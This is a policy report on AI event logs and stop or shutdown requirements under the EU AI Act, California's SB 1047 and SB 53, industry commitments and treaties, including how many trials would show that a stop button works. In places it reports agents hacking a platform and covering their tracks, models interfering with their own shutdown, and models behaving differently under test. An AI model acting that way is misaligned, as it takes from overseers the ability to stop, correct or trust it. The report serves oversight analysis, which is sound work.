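A safeguard can also miss part of a system's traffic without outsiders knowing. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. The filters worked elsewhere, so a test of the public product would not have exposed the gap. A log could have the same kind of gap if one route into a system bypasses it.

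European regulators will have more power than METR, which depends on a company's permission. They can demand the logs of a high-risk system, and the amendment gives the Commission's AI Office powers such as on-site inspections over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. The public cannot read the logs. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions has a right to an explanation of the system's role, but the deployer provides it.

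### How the two logging rules compare

The features that helped or hindered earlier safety requirements give car recorders better prospects than AI logs.

| Feature | Recorder in automated cars | Event log under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can refuse the product | Approval authority, before sale | Outside assessor for some products and biometric systems; otherwise authorities, after sale |
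| Check in one visit | Yes, against a list of events | An inspector can see that a log exists, but not easily whether it covers the right events |
| Owner's own reasons to have it | Showing who was driving | Finding faults, security, billing |
| Working version before the deadline | Yes | Yes |
| Old equipment | Almost none | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| Control of the record afterwards | Protected against tampering in the car | Held by the provider or deployer |

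The AI rule is weakest on outside refusal, the feature with the most support from the earlier cases. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. The European Parliament and Council note in the amendment that outside assessors currently have a role only for the biometric systems on that list. A hospital or bank could refuse to buy a system without a proper log, as insurers refuse tankers without certificates, but its staff would need to know what a proper log contains, and the standard that would define this is unfinished.

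Companies have a business reason to keep logs, because software is hard to repair without a record of what it did. Most high-risk systems will therefore probably have some kind of log by the deadline whether or not anyone enforces the duty, so counting the systems that have logs will not show that the law changed anything.

The problem is likely to be what the logs contain. Firms log what helps them run a product, and may have less interest in keeping entries that would show an applicant how a system treated her. Ships' oil record books have a similar weakness, since the people who might break the rule also write the record. An automatic log is harder to falsify than a handwritten book, but its owner decides what to record and can delete the log after six months.

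The deadline could also move again, since the standards may be late again. A single Pentagon official cancelled the limit on dud bomblets, while changing the AI Act requires both the Parliament and the Council, but in 2026 they did it in less than eight months. If the dates hold, accidents after December 2027 will provide the first real evidence of whether the logs contain what investigators need, because providers must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, generally within 15 days.

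## Stop and shutdown requirements for AI systems

A stop function lets a person halt an AI system while it is running. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have one, as well as an event log. Other laws, company promises and diplomatic statements also refer to stopping AI or keeping it under human control, but the meaning varies.

### Four meanings of shutdown

A person may want to stop a single task. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to move 10,000 customer records to a new database, notices that it is garbling the addresses, and clicks "stop". A chatbot that only writes text stops when the software stops requesting the next word. With an agent, the software must also cancel unfinished tool calls and end any programs or other agents it started. If 4,000 records have already moved, somebody has to finish the move or undo it.

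Groups of agents are harder to shut down than a single agent because stopping one can leave the others running. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks.

An organisation may need to stop a whole system it uses, such as hospital software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Its engineers can cut the software off from patient data and the model, preferably with controls that the AI cannot change. Nurses then have to rank patients themselves, so the hospital needs enough trained staff and a procedure they have practised. The safe state also varies between systems. A loan-scoring system can safely halt at once, but a self-driving car on a motorway or a system that balances a power grid cannot.

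Shutting down every copy of a model that a company runs is a much bigger job. The company loads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, onto thousands of chips in several data centres, some of which may belong to other firms. Staff have to know where all the copies are, including those used for research. The company can quickly block customers' requests as they enter its network, but this does not stop copies it uses internally or agents already running elsewhere.

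If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can shut the model down completely, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run it on their own computers. Websites can delete the file and cloud companies can refuse to run it, but copies on private machines will still work. The 1907 rule on drifting mines dealt with a similar loss of control by requiring the mines to become harmless within an hour. A developer could add a timer to the software that runs the weights, but anyone with the weights can use other software.

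### The "stop" button in the AI Act

The EU's stop function is one of several measures for human oversight in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it:

- understand its abilities and limits and watch for faults;
- stay aware that they may trust its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
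- interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing a system to halt it in a safe state, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". Providers must build oversight measures into the system when this is technically feasible, or else identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A written instruction to disconnect the software could therefore be enough for some systems. The article sets no time limit for the halt and does not define a safe state. Its only exact figure applies to remote biometric identification systems, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

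An inspector can check the stop requirement more easily than the logging requirement, because she can press the button or follow the procedure and see whether the system halts. She would learn less about whether the person in charge would stop it in time. A clerk who has seen the system give 500 sensible answers is likely to trust the next one, which is why the article mentions over-reliance.

A deployer's stop button affects only its own system. If one hospital halts its patient-ranking software because of a dangerous fault, other hospitals may keep using the same product. Article 20 of the EU AI Act addresses this by requiring providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system once they learn it breaks the rules. Like the other postponed high-risk duties, Article 20 and the stop-button requirement will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

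Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, but the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model under Article 93, and to fine a provider that does not comply. Of the provisions discussed here, this is the closest to a shutdown rule that already binds AI companies, but it does not require them to build or test a shutdown mechanism in advance.

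### California's full-shutdown duty

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have gone further. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million, as well as some models that other developers built from them. Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant ending three things:

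- the training of the model;
- the operation of the model wherever the developer controlled it;
- the operation of all modified versions and copies that the developer controlled.

The last two points left out copies outside the developer's control, such as published weights that others had downloaded. Developers of open models had objected that an earlier version might make them responsible for copies they could not control. The narrower wording required only what a developer could do, but it left the hardest kind of shutdown outside the law.

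The bill would have required the developer to describe in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was meeting its duties. A senior officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general.

Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This would have let a second company stop the machines without relying on the developer's software or willingness to act, a role similar to the one ports have with oil tankers.

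The penalties for developers and cluster operators were uneven. If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. A cluster operator without a shutdown capability faced at most $50,000 for a first violation, which would hardly matter to a company that could afford such a cluster.

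Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. This is a fair criticism of the bill's scope, since a small model that controls a water supply may need a stop function more than a large one that writes poems. It is a less convincing objection to the shutdown requirement, because building in a way to stop a model costs little compared with training it.

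California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It does not require developers to be able to shut their models down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for legislation that would let the government block risky training runs. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government could enforce such a rule before a dangerous model exists, when no customers would lose access. The proposal has not become law.

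### What companies have promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

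These are promises about decisions, and none of them requires a stop function. A company could keep its promise not to release a dangerous model and still have no quick way to withdraw one that proves dangerous after release. The companies also set their own risk levels, and the text lets them change their approach if they publicly explain why.

In 2023 Microsoft called on governments to require "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, as GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* reported. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to Reuters, the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat a violation of the code as a failure even if they completed their task. The draft also bars them from hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft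 floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

Microsoft asked for public comments on its new code of conduct over six weeks. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the company was not yet using the code in training but planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide model development from 2027.

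The code is meant to shape a model's behavior through training so that the model does not interfere when somebody tries to turn it off. In case the training fails, people also need a stop function that works whatever the model does, just as satellites need an independent off command. The best arrangement is to have both safeguards and to test the stop function on the assumption that the training has failed.

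### Treaties and diplomatic statements

The only treaty devoted to AI in general is the framework convention that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature in September 2024. It contains no engineering rules. Parties to the convention must adopt measures for "adequate transparency and oversight" and for promoting the reliability of AI systems, and must have a risk management process that includes, where appropriate, testing systems before first use. The Council of Europe describes the convention as technology-neutral and writes that it "does not regulate technology".

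A government could meet the convention's duties with a law that requires stop functions or one that does not mention them. For private companies, it can either apply the convention's principles directly or take other suitable measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and members do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

By mid-2026, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had twenty signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but the EU was the only party. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, so even its general duties were not yet binding.

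Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account stated that AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

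These statements do not bind either country or specify what engineers should build. The two governments agreed in principle, and a later protocol could turn that agreement into a precise rule. But "human control" might mean that an officer approves each strike, that somebody can halt a system in operation, or only that a person decided to switch it on.

| Text | What it would let people stop | Position in early December 2026 |
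|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | One deployed high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model on the EU market | In force; the Commission can ask for withdrawal |
| SB 1047 | Training, and every copy the developer controls | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Amodei's proposal | Risky training runs | Not law |
| Seoul commitments | Nothing already running; companies promise not to develop or deploy | Voluntary |
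| Microsoft's draft code | Any Microsoft model, by training it not to resist | Draft |
| Council of Europe convention | Nothing specific | Only one party by mid-2026 |
| US and Chinese statements | Nothing specific | Not binding |

### What 3,000 successful stops would show

To show with 95% confidence that its stop button fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, according to the rule of three (3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001). In each trial, a test program could start an agent on a task, send the stop command at a random moment and check that nothing is still running. If each trial takes one minute, all 3,000 take 50 hours on one computer or half an hour on 100. To allow for one failure, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total and has to set that number before testing starts.

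This is a small effort compared with firing 3,000 bomblets and searching for the duds. But the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test, and the 3,000 trials would not cover:

- **Other tasks.** An agent that has been working for two days and has started programs on other companies' servers is harder to stop than one that began a minute ago. Running the same short task 3,000 times adds little to running it 100 times.
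- **Failures elsewhere.** The stop command may not get through, as on Galaxy 15, if it depends on the network or login system whose failure caused the emergency.
- **Later versions.** A new model or a change to the software could break the stop function, so the company would have to repeat the test after each update.
- **People.** The test program always sends the command. A tired employee may not notice the problem, or may hesitate to halt a system that customers depend on.
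- **Resistance.** In laboratory tests some models have interfered with their own shutdown, and a model that does this rarely, or only in unusual situations, could pass every trial.

The last problem has no close parallel with munitions, because a model may be able to recognise a test and behave differently, which a fuze cannot do.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 may also be too high for a popular product. If customers press "stop" a million times a day, nearly 1,000 of those commands could fail each day without exceeding the limit. To show a rate below one in a million, the company would need three million trials without a failure, which 1,000 computers could complete in about 50 hours.

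No company could test a full shutdown this way, because each trial would cut off all its customers, and 3,000 trials at one a week would take almost 58 years. A company can find many faults by shutting down one data centre at a time or running a drill on a replica of its network. These tests would not show that its list of copies of the AI system is complete, and any copy missing from the list would keep running.

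### Why AI might have a better record than munitions

Munitions are hard to change once they are made, but a company that runs its model on its own servers can add a stop function to every copy with one software update, perhaps within hours, and can fix any fault it finds the same way. Old stock, the main obstacle to the landmine rules, is then much less of a problem.

Companies also run most copies of the strongest models themselves, and customers use them over the internet. Unlike an army's shells, which lie in depots and then on battlefields, these copies stay where the company can reach them. A regulator would have to deal with only a few companies and the cloud firms that supply their computers.

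Providers have their own reasons to build some stop functions. Customers want a way to halt an agent that repeats a mistake all night, because it wastes computing power and can damage their data.

These advantages are strongest for stopping one task or one system. They apply much less to shutting down every copy of a model, because the company would lose all its income from the model while its rivals kept theirs. If its managers are unsure whether a danger is real, they have a strong reason to wait. Customers' dependence on the model adds to the pressure to wait. A shutdown that cut off hospitals, banks and power companies could itself do serious harm, and that harm would be immediate and certain, while the danger might be uncertain or further off.

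A full-shutdown function would also resemble a satellite's off command in that a company might never need it, so faults could go unnoticed for years as the company added data centres, partners and internal uses. An annual drill in front of an outside auditor would help. SB 1047's audits might have led to similar drills, but none of the texts in force requires them.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the advantages of controlling the model. It can issue a better version but cannot make anyone install it, so old copies remain in use, just as old mines remain in depots. Theft has the same effect, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model outside the developer's control.

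Military AI systems are the closest counterpart to the munitions in the earlier cases, but the new rules mostly exclude them. The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. An army may still want a stop function, because a malfunctioning weapon endangers its own soldiers. But it would set the requirements itself, test the function in secret and judge the results, as the Pentagon did with its bomblets.
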